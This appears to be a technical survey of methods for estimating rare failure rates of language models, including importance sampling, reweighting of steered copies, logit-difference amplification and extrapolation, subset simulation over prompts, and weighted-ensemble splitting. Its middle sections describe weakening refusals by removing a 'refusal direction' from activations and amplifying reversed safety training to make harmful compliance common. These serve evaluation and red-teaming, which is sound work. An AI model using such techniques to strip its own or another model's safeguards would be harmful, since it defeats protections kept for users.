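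Because n_e doesn't depend on which draws failed, it can be low even when the estimate of a rare event is excellent. On the running grid, it ranks the proposals in the wrong order. The mixture aimed at all ten bad cells has an n_e of about 10,000, while the proposal restricted to five of them has the maximum, 20,000, because its weights are all equal. Checking that the weights average about 1 is more useful here. The restricted proposal's weights average 0.0005, which shows that it omits nearly all of the target distribution.

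Another diagnostic measures how heavy the tail of the weights is. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights (the top 424 for 20,000 draws). The fitted shape parameter, k̂, is larger when the tail is heavier. A value above 0.5 suggests that the weights have infinite variance, and above 0.7 they advise warning that the estimate is likely to be unstable. Their method also replaces the largest weights with smoothed values, which reduces the variance but adds some bias. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same thresholds.

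Chatterjee and Diaconis propose checking the largest weight as a share of the total, averaged over repeated simulations, and suggest 1% as a possible threshold. They also give a case where this check fails. The proposal picks each of N values with equal probability, but one value has about half the target probability and the rest share the other half equally. Until a study draws that one value, all its weights are equal and every check on them looks perfect. The same checks can mislead an evaluator whose proposal rarely picks an important bad cell.

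Their main result is that estimating the probability of a rare event takes roughly exp(L) draws, where L is the average of ln(w/p) over failures drawn from the target distribution. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of distance between distributions. With far fewer draws, the estimate will probably be too low. Random sampling has w = 1, so exp(L) is 1/p. On the running grid, that is about 9,100 runs, enough for one expected failure.

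For the mixture aimed at all ten bad cells, exp(L) is 34, but this average is a poor guide to the number of runs needed, because w/p is about 18 for failures in bad cells and 18,000 for those in ordinary cells. The theorem gives a sharp threshold only when ln(w/p) is similar for most failures. Estimating the 91% of the failure rate that comes from bad cells takes a few hundred runs, but estimating the other 9% takes tens of thousands.

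### Learning where a model fails

Kim and colleagues used an algorithm to find the proposal distribution. Their maths problems came from nine templates based on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths, and each template had about 100,000 versions. They tested three small models, asking each problem K times and counting a failure when the majority vote was wrong or tied.

In the three earlier cases where one value accounted for most failures, each model made a specific mistake. Qwen2.5-Math-7B unnecessarily converted cups to teaspoons when a ratio of sugar to water ended in 1. On another template, gpt-oss-20b failed at simple multiplication by 2/7. On a template about harvesting a field, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong when the field measured 35 units.

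Kim and colleagues find such values with the cross-entropy method:

1. Start with a uniform distribution over the values of each parameter.
2. Draw N problems, ask the model and keep the ones it fails.
3. Weight each failure by its probability under the uniform distribution divided by its probability under the current proposal.
4. For each parameter, calculate the weighted share of failures that have each value.
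5. Move the proposal a tenth of the way towards those shares.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for ten rounds in total, then mix the result with the uniform distribution, using λ = 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5.

If a round has no failures, the proposal doesn't change. On the running grid with 2,000 runs per round, this happens in the first round 80% of the time. Once the evaluator finds a failure in a bad cell, the next proposal raises the probabilities of that cell's language, system prompt and topic from 10% to 19% each. That combination becomes about seven times as likely to be sampled, which makes further failures much easier to find.

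The proposal treats the parameters as independent, which works well when only one combination is bad. If two combinations with no levels in common were equally bad, the method would tend to give each of their levels half the probability. Only a quarter of the concentrated runs would then land in either combination, and the rest would mix levels from both.

The method can also concentrate on one group of failures and miss another. Owen used it to estimate the chance that at least one of two independent, normally distributed numbers exceeds 6. The proposal moved towards large values of only one number, and the estimate was about half the true probability. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) used a version of the method in a physics-style simulation and found that the relative error was occasionally very large, so they plotted the median of 20 repetitions.

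#### How much it saved

For Gemini on the field template with K = 16, Kim and colleagues needed 156 times fewer voted answers than uniform sampling for a 99% interval of the same width. This was exceptional, as the next largest reduction at λ = 0.1 was 17-fold and the median of the 52 results at that setting was 2.8-fold. For Gemini on the same template, the reduction was 2.75-fold with K = 8, and there was almost no reduction with K = 4.

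Voting helps because it removes occasional errors and leaves the problems that a model consistently gets wrong. It also changes what the evaluator measures. In a bad cell on the running grid, one response in ten fails, but at least half of 16 responses would fail only about 6 times in 100,000. Most users see only one response. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work less well without voting.

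#### How they checked coverage

The intervals use the normal approximation. To test them, Kim and colleagues drew 100 independent sample sets at each setting and counted how many intervals contained the true rate, which they took from a billion simulated votes. All the votes came from stored responses, between 16 and 40 per problem, so the test shows whether the intervals contain the rate for those responses, not for new ones.

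They reported only settings where at least 98 of the 100 intervals contained the true rate. A method with 95% coverage would pass that check 12% of the time, and one with 97% coverage would pass 42% of the time. They also chose the most efficient combination of sample sizes after seeing the results. An evaluator who doesn't know the true rate can't discard bad settings this way, so a new user would probably save less than reported.

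Kim and colleagues also did not test the method on the rarest failures. They excluded nine pairs of model and template because the stored responses to about 100,000 problems contained no failures at K = 8. The lowest rate they measured was 17 per 100,000, well above the 1 per 100,000 implied by the "five nines" in their title. For the pairs without failures they give an upper limit of 0.53 per 100,000, but they calculated it by treating a million votes resampled from the stored responses as if they were new. There is good evidence that importance sampling saves runs once failures are numerous enough to learn from, but it doesn't show that the method can find failures that a large uniform sample has missed.

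### Searching through prompts

An evaluator can also apply importance sampling to the text of a prompt. Wu and Hilton (2024) began this line of work on language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any commercial chatbot. The prompts were eight kinds of random token strings, such as English words or Python code, and the rare event was the model choosing one particular token next.

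Wu and Hilton used models small enough that they could establish the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random prompts of each kind through each model. For each kind of prompt, they selected up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and they allowed each method about 65,000 model calls. With so few calls, random sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

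Two of their methods search for prompts that trigger the event:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each possible token in each position raises the score of the target token. It makes helpful tokens more likely but chooses each position independently.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) changes one token at a time in a random walk that favours prompts with a high target score. This lets it find combinations of tokens that work only together.

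The other two methods use the model's internal activations and don't need an example of the event. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so n prompts give n² artificial activations. It then counts how many of these would produce the target token. This assumes the two parts are independent. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) measures how far the target token's score falls below the highest score on each prompt, then fits a normal distribution to these gaps to estimate how often the gap would close.

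The table shows typical factors of error, converted from their average squared errors on a logarithmic scale. The last row represents random sampling and uses the best single guess for all target tokens of one kind.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| MHIS | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| GLD | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Constant guess | 13 | 14 | 14 |

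Both search methods did better than the activation methods on average. ITGIS got worse as the models grew, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. MHIS can account for these interactions and did better than ITGIS on the four-layer model, so it is more promising for real systems. But the estimates are still typically off by a factor of five, which is a large error, and they have no confidence intervals.

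The table also makes all the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice. Many of the raw estimates were exactly zero, which would count as an infinite error, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to other target tokens whose true probabilities they knew. The curve turned each zero into a small positive number. An evaluator estimating an unknown failure rate has no known probabilities to fit such a curve to.

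A search method returns zero when it finds no prompt that triggers the event, even if such prompts exist. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a code that can't feasibly be traced back to its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to calculate by treating the hash as random. For this reason, Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation methods, despite their weaker results.

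Defensive mixing would at least give these zeros a valid upper limit. If half of the 65,000 prompts came from the original distribution and no prompt triggered the event, the 95% upper limit would be about 9 in 100,000. That is about nine times the highest probability in their test and 90,000 times the lowest.

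## Can failures be made common in the model's outputs and the true rate worked back?

A model may refuse the same request 99,999 times and comply on the next try. To estimate a rate this low for a fixed prompt, the evaluator has to change how the responses are sampled, because searching for other prompts that trigger the failure doesn't help.

An evaluator can alter a copy of the model so that it fails often on a given prompt, then estimate the original's failure rate by reweighting the copy's failures according to how likely the original was to write the same responses. The evaluator can also alter the copy by several amounts, measure how the failure rate changes, and extrapolate back to the original. Both calculations use the probabilities that the models assign to tokens. Developers have these, as does anyone testing an open model, but outside evaluators of a closed model usually don't.

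### Reweighting whole responses

Reweighting is importance sampling applied to responses instead of cells. Angell and colleagues draw k responses y to a prompt x from an altered copy Q and estimate the failure rate of the original model P as

(1/k) · Σ w(y_i) h(y_i), where w(y) = P(y | x)/Q(y | x)

and h(y) is 1 if the response is a failure and 0 otherwise. A model writes one token at a time, so the weight is a product of ratios, one for each token:

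w(y) = Π_t P(y_t | x, earlier tokens)/Q(y_t | x, earlier tokens).

Small differences between the models therefore compound. For a 200-token response, the weight is about 0.000035 if every ratio is 0.95 and about 17,000 if every ratio is 1.05.

Suppose the original fails once in 10,000 responses and the copy fails half the time. Ideally, the copy makes every failing response exactly 5,000 times more likely, so each failure has a weight of 0.0002. Then 500 responses from the copy give the rate to within about 4.5%. The same precision would take 5 million responses from the original.

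Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, show what is lost when the copy is less than ideal. With n responses, the squared relative error is

(1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where r is the copy's failure rate and χ² is the chi-square divergence between the original's failures and the copy's. A good copy must fail often, but it must also fail in the same ways as the original and in roughly the same proportions.

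#### Building and choosing the copy

Angell and colleagues make their copy by steering, or changing the model's internal activations while it runs. They average the activations separately over 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones, and take the difference between the two averages as the direction associated with refusing. Removing part of the activation along that direction makes the model refuse less often. For sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination, they instead add a vector calculated from responses with and without the trait.

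Stronger steering produces more failures but also makes the copy's text less like the original's, which makes the weights more variable. Angell and colleagues use two techniques to keep the models close:

- Mixing draws each token from a weighted average of the two models' distributions.
- Switching lets the copy write the first few tokens and the original write the rest. The later ratios are then all 1, so only the opening affects the weight.

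Mixing the two models at each token resembles Hesterberg's defensive mixture but gives much weaker protection against large weights. If the original model has a 50% share at every token, each token's ratio is at most 2, but these ratios multiply, so the weight of a 200-token response can still be as high as 2^200. To keep every weight at or below 2, the evaluator can toss a coin once per response to choose which model generates the whole response, then divide the original model's probability of that response by the average of the two models' probabilities.

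The steering strength, mixing share and switching point form a grid of possible settings. For 10% of the requests, Angell and colleagues sample responses under random settings, grade them, and give each setting the score

−Σ w(y_i) h(y_i) log Q_setting(y_i | x).

The setting with the lowest score is the one most likely to produce the failures that the original model would produce. The same pilot responses are used to score every setting, so each one doesn't need a separate sample. The chosen setting gave a lower squared error than the other steering strengths tested, on all the models in that comparison.

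### How well reweighted estimates match direct counts

For each of their harmful requests, Angell and colleagues compared an estimate from 1,000 reweighted responses with a count from 10,000 ordinary ones. Most of the estimates were close to the counts. Overall, reweighting needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses for similar accuracy, and 500 responses were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. Reweighting also did at least as well as ordinary sampling on 20 leading questions testing for sycophancy and 20 testing for hallucination. The gain was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

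The direct counts are too small to check the lowest rates. One failure in 10,000 responses has an exact 95% interval from 0.025 to 5.6 per 10,000. Angell and colleagues also left out every request with a count of zero, which removed 73% of requests for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. This distorts the comparison because a request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of being included, and its measured rate is then at least ten times too high. The comparison convincingly supports the saving for rates that 10,000 responses can measure, but it provides little evidence for estimates such as the 5 in a trillion that the method gave for one request to Phi-4.

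The experiments also covered only single-turn prompts and models that answer without reasoning first. Angell and colleagues give formulas for reasoning models and longer conversations but did not test them. In these formulas, the weight includes the ratio for every reasoning token and every turn, which would probably make the weights more variable. That is a serious limitation now that leading models reason at length and work as agents.

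Yang and colleagues tested reweighting on much rarer events, with true rates they could establish. They train the copy's weights instead of steering its activations:

1. Draw a batch of responses from the current copy.
2. Adjust its weights to raise a smooth score related to the failure, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.
3. Strengthen the penalty if the effective sample size is too low, and relax it if it is high.
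4. Repeat, then draw fresh responses from the finished copy and reweight them.

The training needs no examples of the failure, whereas Angell and colleagues can't use their pilot to choose a setting unless some of its responses fail. But if the penalty is too weak, the copy concentrates on a few ways of failing and the estimate is far too low.

Most of the events in this test were a particular token appearing in a response of up to 50 tokens. The models were GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. A model assigns a probability to every token at each step, including the ones it doesn't pick, so Yang and colleagues could calculate rates as low as 1 in a billion without having to observe the event. For token events with rates between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included.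 For a typical event rarer than 1 in 10 million, only 5% of repeated estimates, each using 128 responses from GPT-2, were off by more than a factor of about 16.

This is strong evidence that reweighting can reach very low rates, but the events were unusually easy to target because the token's own probability guided the training. Harmful advice has no equally direct score. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead samples whole responses with a Markov chain that favours high-scoring ones, but Yang and colleagues found that this method produced no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

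### Extrapolating from a more failure-prone model

Extrapolation grew out of a technique for finding rare behaviour. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that studies the inner workings of models, compares a model's token scores before and after some training and exaggerates the difference:

amplified score = score after + α · (score after − score before).

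In one test, Goodfire trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. Amplification raised the rate of harmful answers to an unrelated question about a marriage from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30. Goodfire called the technique "not a way to measure their prevalence", since the amplified rate is much too high.

Logit-path extrapolation uses several amplified rates to recover the original one. ("Logits" are the token scores.) To study failures that safety training suppressed, the evaluator reverses the effect of the training. Let M be the model before the training and N the model after it. In the notation of Reichherzer and colleagues, the probability of the next token u at amplification level α is

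log P_α(u) = log P_M(u) + α · [log P_M(u) − log P_N(u)] − log Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives N, and setting it to 0 gives M. Higher values go beyond M to models that fail more often than either.

The evaluator measures the failure rate at several high levels, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to M or N. Suppose the rates are 10%, 2% and 0.4% at levels 4, 3 and 2. Each step down divides the rate by five, so the forecast is 1.6 in 10,000 for M, two steps below level 2, and 3.2 in 100,000 for N, one step below M.

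Reichherzer and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-8B, an open model, with a prompt asking for code to compare two secret passwords. Safe code takes the same time whatever the passwords are, while a plain equality test can leak information through its running time. A line fitted to 4,096 graded responses at four levels gave estimates within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct counts for both M and N. The direct counts took about 87 times as many responses.

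Reichherzer and colleagues attribute part of this success to luck. The line stopped fitting just above the range they had fitted, where the rate flattened out as it approached 100%. The formula makes the log-odds between any two next tokens change linearly with α, but a failure rate sums the probabilities of many whole responses, so its logarithm need not change linearly.

### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

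Reichherzer and colleagues propose a method, Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), that needs graded responses at only one amplification level. They amplify the failures as above. To choose the level, they sample ungraded responses, typically 128 at each of a dozen or more levels, and measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each amplified model from M. This divergence tends to rise with the failure rate and level off once nearly every response fails. They use the shape of the divergence curve to guess the range of levels over which the logarithm of the failure rate rises steadily, and pick the highest level in that range.

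They then grade 1,024 new responses at the chosen level, α*. The share that fail gives the rate there, and the token probabilities of those failures give the slope. To see why, write the failure rate as the sum of the probabilities of all failing responses, P(α) = Σ p_α(y). Differentiating its logarithm gives

slope = Σ [p_α(y)/P(α)] · d log p_α(y)/dα.

The term in square brackets is the probability of response y among the failures. The slope is therefore the average, over failures, of how quickly each one's log-probability changes with α, which both models' token probabilities are enough to calculate. The estimate at a lower level β is

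P(α*) · exp(−(α* − β) · slope).

On the password prompt, 124 of 1,024 responses failed at α* = 4.5, which is 5.5 units from N. If the rates of change had a standard deviation of 1 among the failures, the slope would have a standard error of 0.09, which over 5.5 units is enough to change the estimate for N by a factor of 1.6. If the true slope changed steadily by 0.1 per unit, the estimate would be off by a factor of about 4.5, and grading more responses would not reduce that error.

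#### Accuracy and cost

Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on 41 targets, each a combination of a model and a coding task for which direct sampling had found at least five failures. The model completed a short expression in 29 of them and wrote the body of a function from the CWEval benchmark in the other 12. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 targets, 27 of them short expressions and 10 function bodies.

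The comparison included two reweighting methods. One reweights the batch that ALE had already graded. The other uses a graded pilot to choose the amplification level. It applies the scoring rule from Angell and colleagues but not their steering, mixing or switching, so it does not test their full method. In the table, "typical error" is the median factor by which an estimate misses the count, "bias" is the geometric mean of estimate divided by count, and "spread" is the factor by which that ratio scatters. The ideal value for all three is 1.

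| Task and method | Typical error | Bias | Spread | Graded responses | All responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short expressions: ALE extrapolation | 1.36 | 0.91 | 1.78 | 14,300 | 50,200 |
| Short expressions: reweighting ALE's batch | 1.35 | 0.68 | 1.55 | 14,300 | 50,200 |
| Short expressions: reweighting after a graded pilot | 1.19 | 0.85 | 1.32 | 56,100 | 56,100 |
| Function bodies: ALE extrapolation | 1.39 | 1.21 | 2.36 | 7,200 | 19,000 |
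| Function bodies: reweighting ALE's batch | 1.30 | 0.78 | 6.25 | 7,200 | 19,000 |
| Function bodies: reweighting after a graded pilot | 1.42 | 0.52 | 4.10 | 20,700 | 20,700 |

ALE needed about a quarter to a third as many graded responses as the method with a pilot, but almost as many responses overall. This saves a lot if people or an expensive model do the grading. In these tests a parser or an automatic test did it, so the saving would have been small in practice. Both methods need far fewer responses than direct sampling, which can take hundreds of thousands for a single target.

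With the same number of graded responses, ALE's single-batch slope also had a lower typical error than a line through four levels (1.35 versus 2.11) on the 32 short-expression targets that both could estimate.

ALE is sensitive to the choice of level. In a separate test, only 6 of 35 estimates were within a factor of three when the level was one unit above the selected one. ALE gives no estimate if more than half of the graded responses fail. This rule excluded one pair of models whose rates ALE would have overestimated by factors of 10.8 and 71. Reichherzer and colleagues added the rule after collecting the direct counts for that pair, so it is uncertain how well the rule would work on new tasks.

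### Failure forms that the copy rarely writes

The typical errors in the table are similar, but the spreads on function bodies are not. A short expression usually fails in one way, while a whole function can fail in several. Amplification may make one form of failure common while leaving another rare.

Suppose the original model complies openly with a harmful request once in 20,000 responses, and just as often gives the same information inside a fictional story, so its total failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The altered copy complies openly half the time but writes the story only once in 100,000 responses. In a study of 500 responses from the copy, about 250 comply openly, each with a weight of 0.0001. If no story appears, the estimate is about 5 in 100,000, half the true rate. A story appears in about one study in 200. When it does, its weight is 5 and the estimate is about 1%, or 100 times too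 high. The estimator is still unbiased, because the rare large overestimates balance the common underestimates when averaged over many studies.

The results for the function bodies were similar. The table shows six of the 12 targets and gives each estimate as a multiple of the direct count. "Overlap" is the share of failing programs in the direct count that also appeared among the amplified failures.

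| Target | Direct rate per 100,000 | Overlap | ALE extrapolation | Reweighting ALE's batch | Reweighting after a pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later checkpoint | 12 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| YAML file loading, checkpoint 8 | 10 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 |
| YAML file loading, checkpoint 9 | 8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| Login tokens, later checkpoint | 110 | 61% | 1.26 | 4.56 | 1.58 |
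| Encryption, earlier checkpoint | 390 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| Regular expressions, later checkpoint | 19 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 | 0.70 |

On the first encryption target, both reweighting methods gave estimates below 2% of the direct count. They agreed because both sampled from the same family of amplified models, which rarely wrote the programs that mattered. On the YAML task at checkpoint 8, one rare failure in the batch pushed the estimate to 11 times the direct count. Reweighting was usually more accurate than extrapolation when the overlap was nearly complete.

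Extrapolation avoided the worst misses, but it too can miss forms of failure. Suppose open compliance falls from 10% at level 4 to 3.2 in 100,000 at level −1, while the fictional-story form of failure stays at 10 in 100,000 at every level. Nearly all the amplified failures are open compliance, so extrapolation gives 3.2 in 100,000 when the true rate is 13.2 in 100,000.

The YAML results suggest that this is a risk. In the direct counts at checkpoints 8 and 9, every failing program used the safe loading function but didn't catch one type of error. The fine-tuning had trained only the choice of loading function, so reversing that training probably led mostly to a different failure, using the unsafe function. ALE's estimate was 0.86 times the direct count at checkpoint 8 and 0.12 times at checkpoint 9. The good result at checkpoint 8 may therefore be partly luck, and it rests on a direct count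 of only five failures.

Counting the estimates within a factor of three also makes the methods look more alike than they are. ALE and reweighting after a pilot were each that close on ten of the 12 function-body targets, but ALE's largest error was about eightfold, while reweighting's was about 60-fold.

#### What the intervals leave out

Reichherzer and colleagues give 95% bootstrap intervals for these ratios and warn that the intervals can't account for forms of failure absent from a batch. For the first encryption target, the interval for reweighting ALE's batch runs from 0.008 to 0.020. This looks precise, but even at the upper end the estimate misses the direct count by a factor of 50.

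Across the 12 targets, the interval rules out agreement with the direct count five times for extrapolation, twice for reweighting ALE's batch and three times for reweighting after a pilot. If the intervals had 95% coverage, each method would do this less than once on average. Twelve related targets are too few to measure coverage, but enough to show that it is below 95%. Extrapolation does worst because its interval allows for chance errors in the rate and slope, but not for a curved trend.

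A missing form can also fail to show in a method's overall accuracy. When Reichherzer and colleagues reweighted batches from three units above the selected level, the typical error on 35 short-expression targets was only 1.33. But one estimate was 283 times too low, because the batch did not contain the response that had supplied 99.1% of the estimate one unit lower.

A guaranteed upper limit has to allow for forms of failure that the copy never writes. With the coin toss described earlier, no weight exceeds 2, so the limit from n responses can't be much below 6/n. For 500 responses that is 1.2%, or 120 times a true rate of 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would give a limit of 0.6% if none of the 500 responses failed. The 10- to 20-fold saving therefore applies only to the estimate.

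A guaranteed lower limit is much easier to obtain. Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful responses with a steered model, then add up the probabilities that the original model gives to the distinct ones they find. If three such responses have probabilities of 2, 1 and 0.5 in a million, the failure rate for that prompt is at least 3.5 in a million, whatever other harmful responses exist. This limit is certain if the grader is right, rather than holding with 95% confidence. They also assume that a response that has become harmful stays harmful however it continues, so they count a harmful opening at its full probability.

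### Which assumptions the data can test

| Method | What it assumes | What the data can show |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | The copy writes every important failure form often enough to appear in the batch | How variable the observed weights are, but not whether a form is missing |
| Line through several levels | The logarithm of the rate stays straight down to the target | Whether it is straight between the measured levels |
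| Slope from one batch | The slope at the chosen level holds down to the target | How much the curve bends at that level |

Yang and colleagues state the problem for reweighting directly: the observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

ALE reports the reweighted estimate from the same batch as a cross-check. A large gap between the two estimates suggests a bend in the curve or a large sampling error. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate, because both come from the same failures. On the YAML task at checkpoint 9, all three methods underestimated the failure rate by factors of about 8 to 24.

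A better check is to sample directly at a lower level, where the predicted rate is perhaps 1 in 1,000. If the prediction is right, 10,000 graded responses would include about ten failures. Types of failure that decline more slowly would also have begun to appear at that level. This tests part of the extrapolation, but the evaluator still has to assume that the rest of the curve is straight.

### From one prompt to a grid

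An evaluator could estimate the grid rate by drawing prompts at random from the grid, estimating the failure rate for each and averaging the results. This has the same weakness as doing many ordinary runs in a few cells. At 500 responses per prompt, 20,000 runs cover only 40 prompts, and on the running grid there is a 96% chance that none of them comes from a bad cell. If none does, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the grid rate is about 7%, however precise each estimate is.

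It is usually better to draw a new cell and prompt for every response from the altered copy. The probability of drawing a prompt is the same for both models, so it cancels from the weight. The theory in Reichherzer and colleagues allows this design, although their experiments used fixed prompts. If all prompts in a cell have the same failure rate and the copy is ideal for each one, only the variance between cells remains. On the running grid, that would cut the variance 11-fold and the standard error from 7.4 to 2.2 per 100,000.

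Extrapolation works less well on a mixture of cells. Even if the logarithm of the rate follows a straight line within every cell, the slopes may differ. If they do, cells whose rates fall slowly account for a growing share of the failures as the amplification decreases, so the combined curve flattens and a straight line fitted at high amplification underestimates the rate. Extrapolating each cell separately avoids this but requires a batch of failures from each one.

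With reweighting, the evaluator can also sample suspicious cells more often and multiply the cell's weight by the response's weight. If one fair coin flip decides whether to use the cell proposal and another decides whether to use the altered copy, the combined weight is at most 4. After 20,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the grid rate would be 6 in 10,000, compared with 1.5 in 10,000 for ordinary random sampling.

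## Can a rare failure be reached in stages?

Splitting needs only the original model, whereas reweighting and extrapolation both depend on a second model that fails often. The evaluator picks milestones on the way to a failure, estimates how often the model gets from each milestone to the next, and multiplies the results. Engineers have long used one version, subset simulation, to estimate how often structures fail, and statisticians call the wider family sequential Monte Carlo. Every version needs a score that rises as a run gets closer to failing.

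### A product of larger probabilities

Suppose a run fails when its score s reaches L_m, and let L_1 < L_2 < … < L_m be thresholds along the way. Then

P(s ≥ L_m) = P(s ≥ L_1) × P(s ≥ L_2 | s ≥ L_1) × … × P(s ≥ L_m | s ≥ L_(m−1)),

where the bar means "given that". If all six factors are 0.1, the failure has a probability of 1 in a million. A factor of 0.1 is easy to estimate, because 1,000 independent samples give a squared relative error of 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. The squared relative errors of the stages roughly add up:

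ε² ≈ 6 × 0.009 = 0.054, so ε ≈ 23%.

Estimating the probability of a 1-in-a-million event in stages takes 6,000 runs. Direct sampling would need 1/(p · ε²) runs, or about 19 million, where p is the event's probability and ε is the relative standard error. For a 1-in-a-billion event, nine stages of 1,500 samples give the same precision with 13,500 runs, compared with 19 billion for direct sampling.

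This calculation assumes that the evaluator can draw independent samples from the runs that have passed a threshold. Drawing these samples is the hard part in practice, and the published methods differ mainly in how they do it.

### One level, over prompts

Eshra and colleagues apply subset simulation to prompts. Their method, RareTrap, needs only prompts and responses, so it works on closed models. They study responses that waste computing power by running to at least 20,000 tokens or by repeating themselves almost completely. A fixed formula turns 200 random numbers into the 40 tokens of each prompt. A small change in the numbers usually makes a small change in the prompt, so the search can move gradually.

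For very long responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the first level went as follows:

1. Send 1,000 random prompts and record the length of each response.
2. Find the length that the longest tenth of the responses reached, which was 878 tokens. The first factor is 0.1, and those 100 prompts become seeds.
3. Change a seed's numbers slightly and send the new prompt. If the response has at least 878 tokens, move to the new prompt. Otherwise, stay and count the old one again.
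4. Repeat step 3 until there are 900 new samples, which makes 1,000 with the seeds. All of them have responses above 878 tokens.

The longest tenth of these samples set the next threshold, 1,719 tokens, and the one after that was 8,118. In the last set, 335 of 1,000 samples reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate from all 3,700 queries is therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 3.4 in 10,000.

If the samples were independent, the relative error would be about 17%, and direct sampling would need about 100,000 queries to match it. The saving is much smaller when failures are more common. For GPT-5.4, whose estimated failure rate was 1.3%, the 1,900 queries would have replaced at most about 4,800 direct queries.

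Eshra and colleagues checked RareTrap by running it five times in each of four settings and comparing the results with direct sampling. All four averages, and most single runs, fell inside the exact 95% intervals from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of rates in that comparison. Most of their results are for events that are not very rare. In 16 of the 40 tests on open models, at least a tenth of ordinary prompts caused the failure, so 200 queries were enough, and the lowest estimate for an open model was 4.1 in 10,000. There is good evidence that RareTrap works at these rates, but nobody has yet shown that it works at 1 in a million.

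Ties are another weakness. If many responses have the same length, the "longest tenth" may contain a fifth of all responses, but the method still records a factor of 0.1. The current version does not correct for this.

### Splitting a response while the model writes it

An evaluator with one fixed prompt can split partial responses instead. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from molecular simulation. The model writes many responses in parallel and pauses at regular checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the evaluator sorts the partial responses into bins, copies some from the promising bins and drops some from the others.

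Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 partial responses, each with a weight of 0.001, and puts the ten that look suspicious in one bin and the rest in another. The suspicious bin has a total weight of 0.01 and the ordinary bin 0.99. The evaluator redraws 500 from each bin, so each suspicious copy has a weight of 0.01/500 = 0.00002 and each ordinary copy 0.99/500 = 0.00198. The model then continues each copy independently. If 50 suspicious copies end in failure and no ordinary ones do, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.00002 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

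Redrawing changes how many copies each bin has, but not its total weight, and the original model writes every token. The estimate is therefore exactly unbiased for any choice of bins. The bins do affect the variance. Let ψ be the probability that a partial response will end in failure. With many responses, each checkpoint adds to the variance in proportion to

Σ (π_b²/α_b) · (U_b + V_b),

where π_b is the probability of bin b, α_b its share of the copies, V_b the variance of ψ within the bin, and U_b the average variance that the next stretch of text adds to ψ. Good bins group together responses with similar prospects, which keeps V_b small.

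To form bins, Liu and colleagues first cluster responses by the model's internal activations, then later switch to applying the failure score to the text so far. They don't use the score from the start because early text may not show that a failure is coming. The clustering requires access to the activations, but the rest of the method does not.

#### Results on rare toxic stories

Their first test used a small model that writes children's stories, with a classifier scoring the stories for toxicity. A direct sample of 1,048,576 responses to one prompt gave an estimated toxic share of 1.24 per 100,000. Each method then used 14,336 responses per run, over 40 runs. Their method was compared with the reweighting method of Angell and colleagues and with twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which trains a function to predict how promising a partial response is. The latter comes from *Probabilistic Inference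 in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024). *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (August 2026) comes from the same group as Weighted Ensemble. Liu and colleagues class its method with these two, as methods that sample from an altered distribution.

The last column of the table shows the variance of direct sampling divided by the variance of each method, for the same number of responses. A value below 1 means the method did worse than direct sampling.

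| Method | Average estimate per 100,000 | Standard deviation of one run | Runs with an estimate of zero | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% | 0.47 |
| Reweighting an altered copy | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% | 0.62 |
| Weighted Ensemble, toxicity score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random bins | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
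| Weighted Ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.16 |

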